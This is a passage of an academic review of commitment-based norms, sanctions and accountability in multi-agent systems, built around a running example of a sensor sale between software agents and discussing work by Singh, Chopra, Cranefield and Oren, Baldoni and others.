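So far, S and B have disagreed honestly. In a dispute over money, either might also invent a message, alter one, or deny having received one. Chopra and colleagues assume in their 2019 comparison that the network delivers only messages that someone sent, without altering them. Venkatraman and Singh leave faked and denied messages for future work, but suggest that a market might require certified logs before it penalises anyone.

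Digital signatures solve part of the problem. S signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. B therefore cannot invent an offer from S or change $500 to $400, and S cannot plausibly deny making an offer that carries its signature unless someone has stolen its key.

A signature proves where a message came from, but not that it arrived, so an agent can prove what it has received much more easily than what it has sent. B can produce S's signed offer, and S can produce B's signed release. But if B denies receiving S's withdrawal, S can't refute the denial with its own signature. S needs a signed receipt, which B may refuse to give. A bank or courier can supply the missing evidence for payments and deliveries, and the market could do the same for withdrawals by recording when it delivered them.

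A signature also doesn't prove when someone wrote a message. S could receive the payment at 12:10, regret the sale, and sign a withdrawal with the time 11:55 and the vector timestamp [2, 0]. The result would look exactly like messages that had really crossed. To rule this out, S would have to get each message timestamped by an independent service when it sends it. Even then, a signed statement can be false. K's signature on a delivery report proves that K made the report, but K may not have delivered the sensors.

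*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes that both parties keep the record of commitments when agents act for different people and may face forged messages. Each person has a permanent ledger that agents can add to but not delete from, and that should reveal tampering. The state of a commitment depends on what both ledgers record, not on whether a message arrived. Routine updates do not have to wait for a reply, but both sides must sign judgments that change the state of a commitment.

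If S and B have both signed an entry for the withdrawal, neither can later deny it or dispute whether it took effect. But if withdrawing an offer requires both signatures, S again needs B's approval. Chopra and Singh rejected acknowledgements because of this loss of autonomy. Liu's working implementation covers only one person's agents and ledger, so it does not test how the scheme would perform in a dispute between two parties.

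## Where do the shared norms come from, and who enforces them?

Two agents with identical logs can disagree about what one owes the other if they interpret the messages by different rules. Suppose S sends B the message "Ten sensors: $500", and B pays on day 4. In the market where B usually trades, a price quote is an offer, so B infers that S owes the sensors by day 7. In the market S comes from, a quote only reports a price, so S infers that it has not committed to deliver. Better timestamps or signatures would not help, because both agents agree on which messages they exchanged and when.

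A message creates a commitment only under a convention, which is a rule that a community shares about what its messages mean.

### Stating, negotiating and inheriting conventions

In the collection of position statements by Chopra and colleagues, Singh argues that researchers should stop looking for a universal set of message types. His example is the last bid price quoted in an auction, which is both information about where the bidding stands and an offer that commits the auctioneer to giving precedence to anyone who exceeds it. He would let each community define its own message types and maintain the definitions with three operations: adding a type, specialising one for a narrower setting, and generalising one across several settings.

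A sensor market, for example, could keep "quote" for information and add "firm quote" for an offer. It could then specialise "firm quote" for calibrated sensors, so that the message also commits the seller to supply a certificate. Singh warns that a community may accumulate so many variants that it no longer has a standard or, at the other extreme, that its members may use one general type, such as *inform*, for everything.

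Some conventions come from long tradition in a trade, while the parties negotiate others explicitly. Agents can also take on conventions and other norms by joining an organisation. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* develops this idea for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a project in which laboratories, teachers and the public share ocean instruments and data. Each role in an organisation has qualifications a member must meet, privileges it gains and liabilities it accepts. A teacher who joins a summer camp as an educator may use the camp's datasets but must answer pupils' requests for help. If the teacher also wants to borrow a scientist's instrument, the two can agree on extra terms, such as a ban on rebooting it, and the organisation's norms still apply to their agreement.

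### A convention as a set of commitments

Singh separates two levels in even the simplest exchange. On the first level, a merchant's quote commits the merchant to selling at the stated price. On the second, the merchant and the customer are both committed to the claim that a quote has this meaning. If M is the market, S's part in the convention is a dialectical commitment:

C(S, M, true, a quote is an offer to sell)

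The creditor could also be each of the other members individually. S may in addition make a practical commitment to act on the convention, and Singh suggests that a convention prevails in a community only if its members make both kinds of commitment. If S says after the payment that its quote was only information, B can reply that S had already committed itself to the opposite.

But this account seems circular. An agent makes a commitment by sending a message, and the message needs a convention to count as a commitment. If the convention is itself a set of commitments, the members must have made those through earlier messages, which needed conventions too. In practice, the companies behind the agents can stop the regress by signing a membership agreement, written in ordinary language, that a court can interpret. The first conventions then come from language and law, and commitments explain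 only the conventions built on them.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, writing in the same collection, also doubt that commitment can explain convention. They compare an assertion to a cook's remark that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. This "ought" describes what should be true if everything works properly, without placing a duty on anyone. In their view, a convention specifies what ought to be true, in this sense, when an agent sends a certain signal. Singh replies that they have considered only practical commitments and that dialectical ones can express the force of a convention. His reply shows how to represent a convention that a community already has, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

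### When an agent holds another convention or rejects a norm

If S and B have both joined market M, M's convention determines what the quote means, even if S had a different convention in mind. If they share no market, nothing in the messages favours one reading over the other. An observer can then say only that S is in default under B's convention and owes no delivery under S's own. The parties can avoid this problem by naming a rulebook in their first messages.

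Two communities can also set up a joint organisation with its own norms. In Singh's example, a laboratory on Chesapeake Bay and another on Monterey Bay do this so their researchers can use each other's instruments. Norms can still conflict when two organisations regulate the same action, and Fornara and Colombetti list such conflicts as an open problem. Agents that write free text may share no stated convention. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that agents built on language models coordinate in natural language, whose ambiguity can cause the misunderstandings that formal languages reduced.

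An agent may also reject a norm it never agreed to. *Norms and Organizations* (Singh, 2025), a set of course slides, defines a norm as a rule of encounter that the participants have agreed to. If one agent announces that another owes it something, the slides label the announcement "delusional" and advise the supposed debtor to ignore it. A market therefore cannot bind an outsider by publishing rules, though it can refuse to let the outsider trade. Frank Dignum similarly argues that for an institution to regulate agents according to their commitments, the agents must know of it and agree to it, at least implicitly.

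Members have less room to object, because joining counts as agreement. S cannot join the market and later reject its rule on late deliveries. Leaving does not necessarily free S either, since in Singh's model some norms of a role may outlast the membership. The two laboratories must both agree to change the terms of their affiliation, and a laboratory that cannot get its change may end the affiliation under the existing terms. A seller in a large market rarely has that much influence and may have to accept new rules or leave.

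### Commitments and directed obligations

Apart from the difference in origin, Singh gives three reasons for distinguishing commitments from directed obligations, which are duties one agent owes another. Agents can delegate, assign and release commitments. A commitment has an organisation as its context. Obligations have a moral connotation that commitments lack, so breaking a commitment is not necessarily immoral.

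The first two reasons are not decisive, because a lender can also sell or forgive a debt, and legal obligations also have a context, the legal system. Origin matters more, although a commitment need not come from a separate promise. If the market's rules require sellers to report defective sensors, S can become committed to reporting them just by applying to join.

### Harms that nobody promised to avoid

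Suppose S delivers B's sensors on time and then sends B's order to B's main competitor. The order shows what B is about to build, so the leak could cost B far more than $500. Yet S has discharged its only commitment, so a monitor that looks for open commitments would report that S has complied. In the collection by Chopra and colleagues, Jamal Bentahar objects that an agent can settle its commitments through unauthorised actions, or break rules it never committed to.

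B could have asked S to commit to secrecy, but would have had to anticipate this and every other danger before each purchase. A prohibition in the seller's role protects every buyer without a separate promise, and leaves sellers free to do anything the market has not ruled out. Bentahar recommends this approach for protocols in general because the list of forbidden actions is usually much shorter than the list of permitted ones.

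Singh gives prohibitions and other norms the same form as commitments, with a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. The table applies his main types of norm to the sensor market.

| Norm | Meaning | Example | What violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject will bring something about if a condition holds | S will deliver if B pays | B pays and S does not deliver |
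| Authorization | The subject may do something if a condition holds | S may read B's stock database on weekdays | S reads it on a Sunday |
| Prohibition | The subject must not do something if a condition holds | S must not show a buyer's order to anyone outside the market | S sends B's order to an outside competitor |
| Power | The subject can bring something about by declaring it if a condition holds | The market can expel a member by announcing it | The market announces an expulsion and it has no effect |

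Under this definition of authorization, an agent is at fault when it goes beyond what it was allowed to do. Singh's 2025 slides instead hold the authorizing party accountable. If B has authorized S to read the database on weekdays and the database rejects S on a Tuesday, B is accountable to S for that failure. Both kinds of failure can happen, so a market that uses authorizations should specify which of them it records as violations.

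Prohibitions can also conflict with commitments. If S uses a courier from outside the market, S cannot deliver without disclosing part of B's order, such as the address. Singh advises designers to check that no norm forbids an agent from doing what it has committed to do. Here the market could exempt the details a courier needs.

A prohibition covers only the actions its writers foresaw, and only agents that have accepted the role it applies to. If the competitor passes B's order on to others, the market's norms do not apply to the competitor, so B would have to rely on the law or on a promise by the competitor.

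### Hohfeld's distinctions

Singh's treatment of norms draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who found that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. Hohfeld separated them into pairs, so that whenever one party has the first member of a pair, the other party has the second. The 2025 slides list four of these pairs, and the sensor sale contains all of them:

- **Claim and duty.** Once B has paid, B has a claim to the sensors and S has a duty to deliver them.
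- **Privilege and exposure.** B is free to buy its sensors elsewhere, and S is exposed to losing the sale.
- **Power and liability.** While the offer is open, B can place S under a duty by paying. B therefore has a power, and S has the matching liability.
- **Immunity and disability.** S cannot make B owe anything just by sending a message. B is immune to such attempts, and S lacks the ability to bind B.

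In these terms, S's offer gives B a power on day 1, and B's payment turns it into a claim. A log that recorded only duties would contain no entry for S and B until B paid, even though B could already bind S to the sale by paying.

An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. In an example from the governance paper, a system administrator has the power to admit people to the Ocean Observatories Initiative by creating accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates an account without approval, the account still works and its holder becomes a member. The organisation may later revoke the account and punish the administrator. An observer must record both the new membership and the violation, because other members may already have dealt with the new member in good faith.

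### Preventing violations or responding to them

Regimentation makes violations impossible, while regulation leaves them possible and provides a response when they occur. The slides give the example of a car insurer that wants mechanics to get its approval before ordering any replacement part that costs more than $500. The insurer could regiment the mechanics by giving them software that blocks these orders until the insurer approves them. Or it could regulate them by having each mechanic commit to getting approval first. A mechanic who needs a part urgently could then order it and explain afterwards, and the insurer could tell from the sequence of messages that the mechanic had broken the commitment.

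Singh insists that a norm must be violable. If no agent can break a rule, designers don't need to model it as a commitment. He also complains that software engineers new to commitments immediately ask how to guarantee that agents keep them. They seem to assume, he writes, that agents would behave perfectly if nobody modelled their commitments.

His own design for the ocean project nevertheless combines the two methods. The project's software blocks any action within its system that the agent is not authorized to take, much as a password blocks access to a file. But the project cannot block actions outside the system, such as a borrower changing the firmware on an instrument in their own laboratory or publishing data on another website. It prohibits these actions instead, and each prohibition needs a sanction because the project has no other way to enforce it.

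This division seems right for the sensor market too. Regimentation would help little with late deliveries, which B can often tolerate and S can compensate B for. But no penalty can make B's order secret again after a leak. If the market can easily hide the buyer's identity from sellers, it should do so rather than rely on punishing them afterwards.

### Cancelling after a tsunami or for a better price

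Singh lets debtors cancel their commitments at will, because a rule requiring the creditor's consent would be a form of regimentation. A creditor who wants protection should make sure that an improper cancellation has consequences, which the context decides.

In Singh's example, a merchant cancels because a tsunami has destroyed the manufacturing plant, and refunds the customer. Another merchant cancels because the goods now fetch a higher price. An electronic marketplace could accept the first cancellation as legitimate and respond to the second by revoking the merchant's credentials or going to court for fraud. The two cancellation messages may be identical, so to tell the cases apart the marketplace needs evidence from outside the log, such as a report on the plant or a record of a later sale to someone else.

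Singh argues that if a merchant can cancel unfairly without consequence, then either the designers of the marketplace made a mistake or the customer was unwise to join it and trust that merchant. This is a harsh answer for a buyer who has access to only one marketplace. It also means that the protection a commitment offers depends heavily on the quality of the institution behind it.

The parties can settle some consequences in advance. The slides reproduce a contract in which a university juggling club agrees to perform at a dinner for £160, including a £90 deposit. If the club has to cancel, it refunds everything. If the organisers cancel with at least 24 hours' notice, the club keeps £90 and returns the rest. The contract does not cover cancellation by the organisers with less notice. It also forbids the jugglers to drink alcohol before they finish but specifies no sanction, so the organisers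 would have to decide how to respond if a juggler drank.

### Who applies which sanction

Sanctions can be rewards as well as punishments. *Classifying Sanctions and Designing a Conceptual Sanctioning Process for Socio-Technical Systems* defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation of an expectation or to compliance with one. A market that moves punctual sellers to the top of its listings is therefore using a sanction.

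The governance paper considers only punishments, which differ in who can impose them. An instrument's owner can give a careless borrower a poor rating or complain to the organisation. Only the organisation can eject the borrower. It can also require the borrower to replace a damaged instrument, or to issue a public retraction after publishing data without permission. According to the slides, an organisation's main power over its members is the threat of expulsion. This threat has little effect on a seller that is about to leave anyway or can return under a new name.

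Complaints may have to pass through several organisations. Suppose Ryzard, a researcher at the Monterey laboratory, misuses an instrument belonging to Bejan at the Chesapeake laboratory. Bejan complains to Chesapeake, which forwards the complaint through the joint organisation to Monterey. Monterey then has a reason to punish Ryzard, because it risks expulsion from the joint organisation if it doesn't. Outsiders therefore don't have to control him directly.

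A duty to respond to violations can itself be a commitment. If the market promises to refund B when S defaults, it becomes the debtor of

C(M, B, S violates C(S, B, paid, delivered), B receives a refund)

In the slides' example about health wearable data, a company commits to imposing a sanction within ten days if the ban on forwarding a user's data is violated more than twice in a year. Such commitments let B see whether the enforcer has done its job, but they leave open who enforces them against the market. In the ocean project, each organisation answers to a larger one, up to the project as a whole, which only courts or public pressure can hold to account.

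An organisation can also excuse a violation. Singh imagines a researcher who finds a severe algae bloom in Chesapeake Bay and tells the press, although the collaboration forbids members to publish on their own. The organisation decides against a penalty because the disclosure protected public health. It changes its policy on sanctions but keeps the prohibition, so the record still shows a violation. The next section covers the hearing that should come before such a decision.

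### Can people write these specifications?

All of this requires someone to write the norms down correctly. Telang and Singh (2012), in *Comma*, tested whether people can do this for commitments. Comma is a method for modelling business relationships with a library of ready-made patterns. The user divides a scenario into parts that match the patterns, identifies the roles and tasks, fills them in, and then adapts the message charts that come with each pattern. The pattern for outsourcing, for example, contains four commitments. It would cover the case in which S hires W to deliver B's sensors:

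- S commits to B that the delivery will happen if B pays.
- W commits to B to deliver.
- S commits to paying W if W makes that commitment to B.
- W commits to making it if S pays.

Telang and Singh compared Comma with a method based on RosettaNet, an industry standard that specifies individual exchanges between two companies, such as a purchase order and its reply. The participants, 34 graduate students in computer science, first modelled a company that sells medical equipment and hires other firms to manufacture and ship it. In two later exercises, they changed a supplied model to add a reseller or to remove the manufacturers. Telang and Singh formed groups of similar skill for the first exercise, then mixed the groups and had each use both methods in the other two.

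Experts judged the models from the first exercise. They found that 93 per cent of the Comma models and 77 per cent of the RosettaNet models covered the whole scenario, and that 87 per cent of the Comma models and 44 per cent of the RosettaNet models contained nothing irrelevant. The gap was largest for the conditions on when an agent may send a message, such as shipping only after an order. Comma users included all the necessary conditions in 81 per cent of cases and RosettaNet users in 33 per cent. Almost all the RosettaNet users made the customer pay only after shipment, although nothing in the business required it, while many Comma users allowed payment before or after.

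The results for time were less favourable. The table gives the average number of hours that students reported.

| Exercise | Comma | RosettaNet | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the model | 7.19 | 10.05 | Yes |
| Create the message charts | 6.22 | 6.73 | No |
| Add a reseller to the model | 7.59 | 4.84 | Yes |
| Add a reseller to the charts | 1.42 | 2.26 | No |
| Remove manufacturers from the model | 2.77 | 3.74 | No |
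| Remove manufacturers from the charts | 0.70 | 1.29 | No |

Comma was significantly faster in one task and significantly slower in another. Telang and Singh attribute the slower result partly to the students having to redraw Comma's diagrams in general-purpose software, whereas a RosettaNet model is a list of text that anyone can edit quickly. The students also found it hard to combine the patterns, which accounted for much of the extreme difficulty they reported with Comma models.

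The study gives reasonable evidence that students can use commitment patterns to describe a business of moderate size, and that the patterns help them avoid omissions. The evidence is weaker for professionals, who must also fit new models to old computer systems. Telang and Singh tested the differences in time for statistical significance but not the differences in quality, and they were evaluating their own method.

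Singh and Telang also took part in the follow-up work. With Kalia, they report in *Engineering Service Engagements via Commitments* that Comma produced more flexible models that other people found easier to understand, with less time and effort. The three also compared Comma with a method based on HL7, a health care messaging standard, in *Modeling Healthcare Processes Using Commitments* (2015), where 47 people worked on a process for diagnosing breast cancer. *Engineering Commitment-based Business Protocols with the 2CL Methodology* covers another method and relies on interviews with volunteers after the method was explained to them. Such interviews can show whether people like a method, but not whether they make fewer mistakes with it.

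The students in the 2012 study wrote commitments but no prohibitions or sanctions. Prohibitions and sanctions may be harder to write, because a description of a sale names the goods and the payment but seldom mentions how a seller could misuse an order.

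## Does a record of broken commitments amount to accountability?

Suppose B pays on day 4, S has until the end of day 7 to deliver, and the sensors arrive on day 8. B can use the log to establish that S broke its commitment. But the log does not make S explain the delay, compensate B or do better next time, and researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary for accountability. Some think a norm that entitles B to demand an explanation is enough. Others would also design the organisation so that the accountable party can always be found, or build agents that can explain their conduct and question each other's explanations.

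The answer depends on what accountability means. Kaba, cited by Cranefield and Oren, reviewed 217 articles on non-governmental organisations' accountability and identified 113 different conceptions of it.

### From information to judgment

There is at least a minimal consensus that accountability means answering to someone, after the event, for work done on their behalf. Cranefield and Oren follow Schillemans, a scholar of public administration, who divides the process into three phases. The table applies these phases to the late sensors.

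| Phase | What happens | In the sensor sale | What a commitment record supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The account-giver reports on its conduct | S reports that it sent the sensors on day 7 | What S owed, the deadline, and evidence that S missed it |
| Debate | The account-taker asks questions, and the account-giver explains and defends itself | B asks why S waited, and S replies that a burst pipe closed its warehouse | The terms of the sale, but not S's reasons |
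| Judgment | The account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides on any consequences | B accepts the excuse but asks for $20 back | Any refund or penalty that the rules already provide for |

A commitment record mainly serves the information phase. It resembles an estate's account books, which an auditor could check against clear standards to see whether the steward had managed the money honestly. The political scientists Day and Klein trace one kind of accountability to such audits, and another to ancient Athens, where officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year. An account in the Athenian sense is a story that explains or excuses what someone did. S's explanation that a pipe burst is an account of this kind, and it will appear in the log only if S mentions it in a message.

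The judgment phase can end in a remedy, and Cranefield and Oren borrow four types from Gibbons's work on public services. For the late sensors, redress would be getting them to B by the fastest available route, and compensation would be paying for B's losses. The market could also impose a sanction on S, or require S to change its dispatch procedure to prevent another delay.

The parties can agree on some of these remedies in advance, as with the refund commitments described earlier. But to prevent another late delivery, they need to know why this one was late. If the cause was a burst pipe, S needs a plumber or a second warehouse, and a list of S's late deliveries would not show that.

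In work on human institutions that Cranefield and Oren also discuss, Fox calls transparency "opaque" when an institution only makes existing information available. The capacity to demand explanations creates a soft form of accountability, and the further capacity to impose sanctions or provide compensation creates the hard form. By this standard, a log without the later phases gives a buyer transparency but not accountability, because the buyer can read it but cannot question the seller.

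### Is the right to ask enough?

In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh define accountability as one party's standing to call on another to explain its actions. Standing, a legal term for the right to bring a complaint, comes from an expectation that the organisation recognises as legitimate. For example, the members of a group may expect whoever leaves the meeting room last to switch off the lights. If the organisation adopts this as a rule, the last person out becomes accountable for lights left on.

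A commitment is one kind of legitimate expectation, in which the debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. S is therefore accountable to B for the delivery before anything goes wrong. The commitment gives B standing to call S to account, and a record of the violation is evidence B can use when it does so.

Chopra and Singh distinguish accountability from traceability, the ability to establish who performed an action. In their example from *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), Alice gets Bob to do something she is not supposed to do, so that the action is traced to Bob. Alice is still accountable for the requirement she violated, and may face a harsher sanction for acting in bad faith.

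They also object to treating accountability as punishment. Suppose a nurse must not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription, and will lose his bonus if he does. If accountability were only the penalty, the rule would mean "get a prescription or lose your bonus", and a nurse who gave up the bonus would owe nobody an explanation. A nurse who gives the drug to a dying patient may know that the hospital will not punish him and might even reward him, but he still has to account for what he did.

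The same argument applies to a refund of $20 for each day of delay. If S pays it but refuses to discuss the delay, S has compensated B but has not given an account. The market's rules could treat the refund as settling everything, which may be sensible for small orders. S would then no longer be accountable for delivering on time, only for either doing so or paying the refund.

Chopra and Singh illustrate their approach with Abraham and Reddy's study of a 501-bed hospital. Abraham and Reddy found many problems in how the emergency department transferred patients to the neurosciences department. Nurses near the end of a shift did not report free beds, because a new patient meant an hour of cumbersome work. Patients arrived with incomplete laboratory tests, and the nurse in charge of the emergency department did not think the department was responsible for keeping patients well prepared.

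Chopra and Singh assign an accountable party to each problem. The neurosciences department commits to the hospital to report a bed as soon as it is free. The emergency department commits to the patient to complete the tests, while the hospital gives its employees the power to decline work beyond their capacity. They acknowledge that a commitment will not make anyone report a bed, but it gives the hospital grounds to hold the department to account when nobody does.

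This exercise was done only on paper, so it shows that norms can express who should answer for each problem, but not that using them would improve transfers. It also doesn't establish what an adequate answer would be. The formula C(S, B, paid, delivered) specifies what S must deliver, but not what S must tell B if it fails to deliver, or how soon.

### Designing an organisation for accountability

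*The AThOS Project*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, reports on a two-year project at the University of Turin that ended in 2017. The project aimed to make accountability a design property of a system, so that one could identify the accountable parties in any state the system reached.

In their example, a worker on a house under construction prepares a wall with dark filler left over from another job. The painter has agreed a price for painting the wall white, but covering the filler takes more paint than the price allows for. The worker did the assigned job, the painter never asked for a light surface, and the organisation did not check that the two had coordinated. Baldoni and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say who is accountable, because nobody had made the expectations explicit.

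They propose five principles, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient:

1. All interactions for which agents may have to account take place within a single organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role that it defines.
3. An agent must know what powers come with a role before taking it on.
4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
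5. An agent must be able to state what it needs in order to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject these provisions.

The last principle resolves the painter's case. Before accepting the job, the painter asks for a white wall. The organisation agrees and makes a white surface part of the worker's job, which the worker accepts. A worker who then uses dark filler is accountable for the result. If the painter accepts the job without asking for a white wall, the painter has declared that the job can be done without one and is accountable for that claim.

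Baldoni and colleagues put the principles into practice with a protocol called ADOPT. An agent first asks to join in a particular role and, once accepted, commits to using the powers of that role when the organisation asks it to. The organisation and the agent then negotiate each goal and its provisions. If A is the agent and O the organisation, the agent's commitment is

C(A, O, goal assigned ∧ provisions supplied, goal achieved)

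The organisation commits in turn to assigning the goal and supplying the provisions if the agent accepts. If the white wall never appears, the painter's commitment is never detached, so the organisation is in default, not the painter.

ADOPT specifies who owes what in more detail than a simple offer does, but it has no procedure for giving an account. Cranefield and Oren describe later work by Baldoni and colleagues that adds one. An accountability agreement is a norm that names an account-giver, an account-taker and a task, specifies when the account-taker may ask for an account, and provides one or more templates for the reply. The account is a sequence of events.

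For example, S and its courier, K, could agree that S may ask for an account if a parcel has not arrived by noon on the last day, and that K must reply with the parcel's movements and the reason for any stop. If K reports that its van has broken down, S can send another van and still meet its midnight deadline. Baldoni and colleagues call a plan for dealing with such an account a recovery strategy, and show formally how adding one makes a workflow robust against the relevant disturbance.

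A large task may involve several agents that each know only about their own part. Baldoni and colleagues arrange the agents in a tree, in which an agent can assemble its account from those of the agents below it. Further rules link the state of each agreement to the agents' goals. Baldoni and colleagues implemented the approach as an extension of JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems.

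This improves on recording a breach after the deadline, because S learns of the problem in time to fix it. But a recovery strategy works only for the kinds of failure its designer foresaw. Cranefield and Oren place the work in the information phase. It assumes fairly similar agents who share a view of the task, so a single list of events is a sufficient account for them. Companies trading in an open market, by contrast, may not even agree on what went wrong.

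The principles also limit what an agent has to answer for. Unless secrecy is part of its role, a seller that leaks B's order could reply that it never accepted secrecy as a goal.

### What an agent needs in order to explain itself

Cranefield and Oren consider norms and commitments important for accountability but insufficient. They illustrate what is missing with a fictional earthquake, in which a robot carrying supplies to wounded people gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route. The supply robot takes another route, meets an unmapped obstacle and arrives several hours late, by which time the wounded are in much worse condition.

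The human operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route, then asks the rescue robot why it was in the way. The operator accepts both answers but wants to know why the first robot did not request a new aerial map. That robot replies that its norms allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour for earthquakes, orders the mapping drones to fly more often, and sends a delivery drone with the supplies.

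A commitment record might show that the robot was late, but the main thing to correct was the norm about maps, which the robot had followed. A program that compares conduct with existing norms would find no violation of that norm. The operator found the problem by asking follow-up questions that no one could have listed in advance.

The operator in the scenario also makes a mistake by postponing maintenance to make time for the extra flights. A few days later, several drones stop working. The supervisor investigates and introduces a rule that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance. Cranefield and Oren warn that such remedies can accumulate into bureaucracy, as when universities require staff to document more and more of what they do. They invented the case, so it is not evidence that real agents would handle the questions this well.

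To take part in such a process, an agent would have to keep much more than its messages. Cranefield and Oren call this additional information a trace. It includes the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the results. There is no settled standard for what is relevant, and the trace may contain information about other people. For example, S might have to reveal another customer's order to explain its delay. If the account-taker is human, the agent must also condense the trace into an answer they have time to read.

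An account-taker has to decide whether asking for an account is worth the effort. In one of Cranefield and Oren's examples, a taxi arrives at the airport 31 minutes late. A passenger who misses an expensive flight may want to complain, but for most passengers complaining would take more effort than it was worth. Similarly, even if a monitor can detect every late delivery in a market, buyers may reasonably ignore most of them.

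Cranefield and Oren also disagree with Chopra and Singh about who can be an account-giver. For Chopra and Singh, only people and organisations can be accountable, so it makes little sense to call scheduling software accountable to its users. If S is a program, the company that runs it must answer to B. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give accounts and demand them from others.

The two views are compatible if S supplies the explanations and its company bears the consequences. In their 2021 paper, Chopra and Singh agree that it is useful for agents to be able to explain and adapt their reasoning, as Cranefield and Oren had proposed in earlier work with Vasconcelos. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call the relation "accountability" or reserve the word for the whole process. The choice still affects designers' work. Under Chopra and Singh's definition, a designer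 has provided for accountability once every expectation has an accountable party, while Cranefield and Oren's also requires the designer to make sure that the parties can hold a useful conversation.

### When the courier fails

Suppose S gives the sensors to K on day 5, and K has agreed to deliver them to B by the end of day 7. K leaves the parcel in its depot and misses the deadline. According to Singh's 2025 slides, a debtor that delegates a commitment makes another party accountable, but may remain "on the hook too". The table shows who is accountable for the missing sensors under different arrangements.

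| Arrangement | Who owes the delivery to whom | Who answers to B | Who answers to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S hires K but keeps the commitment to itself | S owes it to B, and K owes it to S | S | K |
| S delegates to K and retains responsibility | S and K both owe it to B | S and K | Nobody, unless K also made a commitment to S |
| S delegates to K without retaining responsibility | K owes it to B | K | Nobody, unless K also made a commitment to S |

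If S retains responsibility, two commitments are active after the handover:

C(S, B, true, delivered)

C(K, B, true, delivered)

Delivery by K would have discharged both commitments. Since K failed to deliver, B can demand an explanation from either company. B may judge S less harshly if S explains that it gave K the parcel two days before the deadline. But S cannot just refer B to K, because S also violated a commitment to B.

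If S does not retain responsibility, only the second of these commitments remains, and B must pursue K, a courier it may not have chosen. This is a serious loss for B if K is unreliable or has no money. The usual rules for delegation do not require the creditor's consent, so a market could protect buyers by making S retain responsibility unless B agrees otherwise.

S also needs protection. K's commitment to B does not by itself entitle S to an explanation from K. For that, S needs its own contract with the courier:

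C(K, S, S pays K's fee, delivered)

Singh's slides contain another arrangement, which is easy to mistake for a promise to deliver:

C(S, B, paid, C(K, B, true, delivered))

Here S owes B only a commitment by K. Once K makes that commitment, S has discharged its own, even if the parcel never leaves the depot. A buyer should therefore check whether a seller has offered to deliver the goods or to find someone who will commit to delivering them.

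K caused the delay in each of these arrangements, but S may still have to answer for it. Chopra and Singh give similar examples in the 2014 paper. A patient may hold a hospital accountable for private information that a nurse leaked. Customers may hold a network provider accountable for a lost connection even if an outside attacker caused it. Management charts likewise separate the people responsible for a piece of work from the one person accountable for it.

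An agent can also cause a failure without having to answer to the creditor. Suppose S gave K the wrong address and did not retain responsibility for the delivery. K must answer to B and can explain that S made the mistake. But S no longer owes B the delivery. If S had committed to K that the address was correct, K could hold S to account. Each company would then answer to its own creditor, and their explanations would lead to the cause.

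Causation plays a larger part in the account by Baldoni and colleagues. They hold an agent accountable only if it could reason and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to act differently. S might meet these conditions because it chose K, or fail to meet them because it handed over the parcel on time. The answer is clearer under the principle about provisions. If S had made K's performance a condition of its promise and the market had accepted this, K's failure would excuse S. If S promised delivery without that condition, it took on the risk that K would fail.

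When an agent is the first in a chain to miss its goal, Baldoni and colleagues also hold it accountable for later goals that depend on that one. Suppose B needs the sensors for a machine that it has promised to D by day 9. If K knew its place in the chain, it could be accountable for the late machine as well as the late parcel. This could be a heavy burden for a courier that charged a few dollars. B would still have to answer to D under its own commitment.

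It seems best to use the causal test when judging an account, not when deciding who must give one. B usually cannot know whether S or K caused the delay until it asks them. If B had to prove the cause before asking, both companies could avoid being held accountable by staying silent.

### Nala and the silent defaulter

Sloan and Ajmeri, in *Commitment-Based Negotiation Semantics*, apply commitments to bargaining. Their system, Nala, specifies what each message in a negotiation does to the parties' commitments. It uses BSPL to determine which messages an agent may send. These are the main rules:

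| Message | Effect on commitments | State of the negotiation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The sender makes a conditional commitment | Active |
| Counter | The sender makes a new offer in place of the one it has rejected | Active |
| Reject | The receiver of the offer releases its maker | Failed |
| Accept | The receiver of the offer makes a matching commitment | Successful |
| Cancel | The sender violates a commitment that is already detached | Successful, but with a broken agreement |

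Sloan and Ajmeri demonstrate the rules in Coloured Trails, a game for studying negotiation. Players cross a board of coloured squares, and each step costs them a tile of the matching colour. Alex needs a yellow tile and has a blue one to spare, so he offers Becka a trade:

C(Alex, Becka, Becka gives yellow, Alex gives blue)

Becka accepts, which creates the matching commitment:

C(Becka, Alex, Alex gives blue, Becka gives yellow)

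Alex hands over the blue tile and sends a message to report it. This discharges his commitment and detaches hers. If Becka now sends "cancel", she violates her commitment and becomes accountable to Alex.

The evaluation consists of diagrams of such exchanges on a 16-square board. The diagrams show how the rules apply to rejected, accepted and countered offers, and that the rules identify Becka as the defaulter when she cancels. Sloan and Ajmeri did not measure how agents perform with Nala or compare it with another protocol, so there is no evidence that it makes agents more reliable or their negotiations more successful. The abstract of a later version, *Commitment-Based Negotiation Semantics for Accountability in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sloan and Ajmeri, 2023), again describes an illustrative case study in a game.

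Nala also has a gap that a dishonest player could exploit. Becka becomes accountable by sending "cancel", but she could keep both tiles and send nothing. Without a deadline, her commitment would remain detached. Sloan and Ajmeri mention time limits as a possible extension, which would solve this problem.

They concede that Nala has no mechanism for representing accountability itself. For instance, if an acceptance message gets lost and the offer expires, the rules do not determine who should answer for the failed trade. Nala also has no message that Alex could use to ask Becka why she cancelled, so it stops before the debate phase.

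### Is it only bookkeeping?

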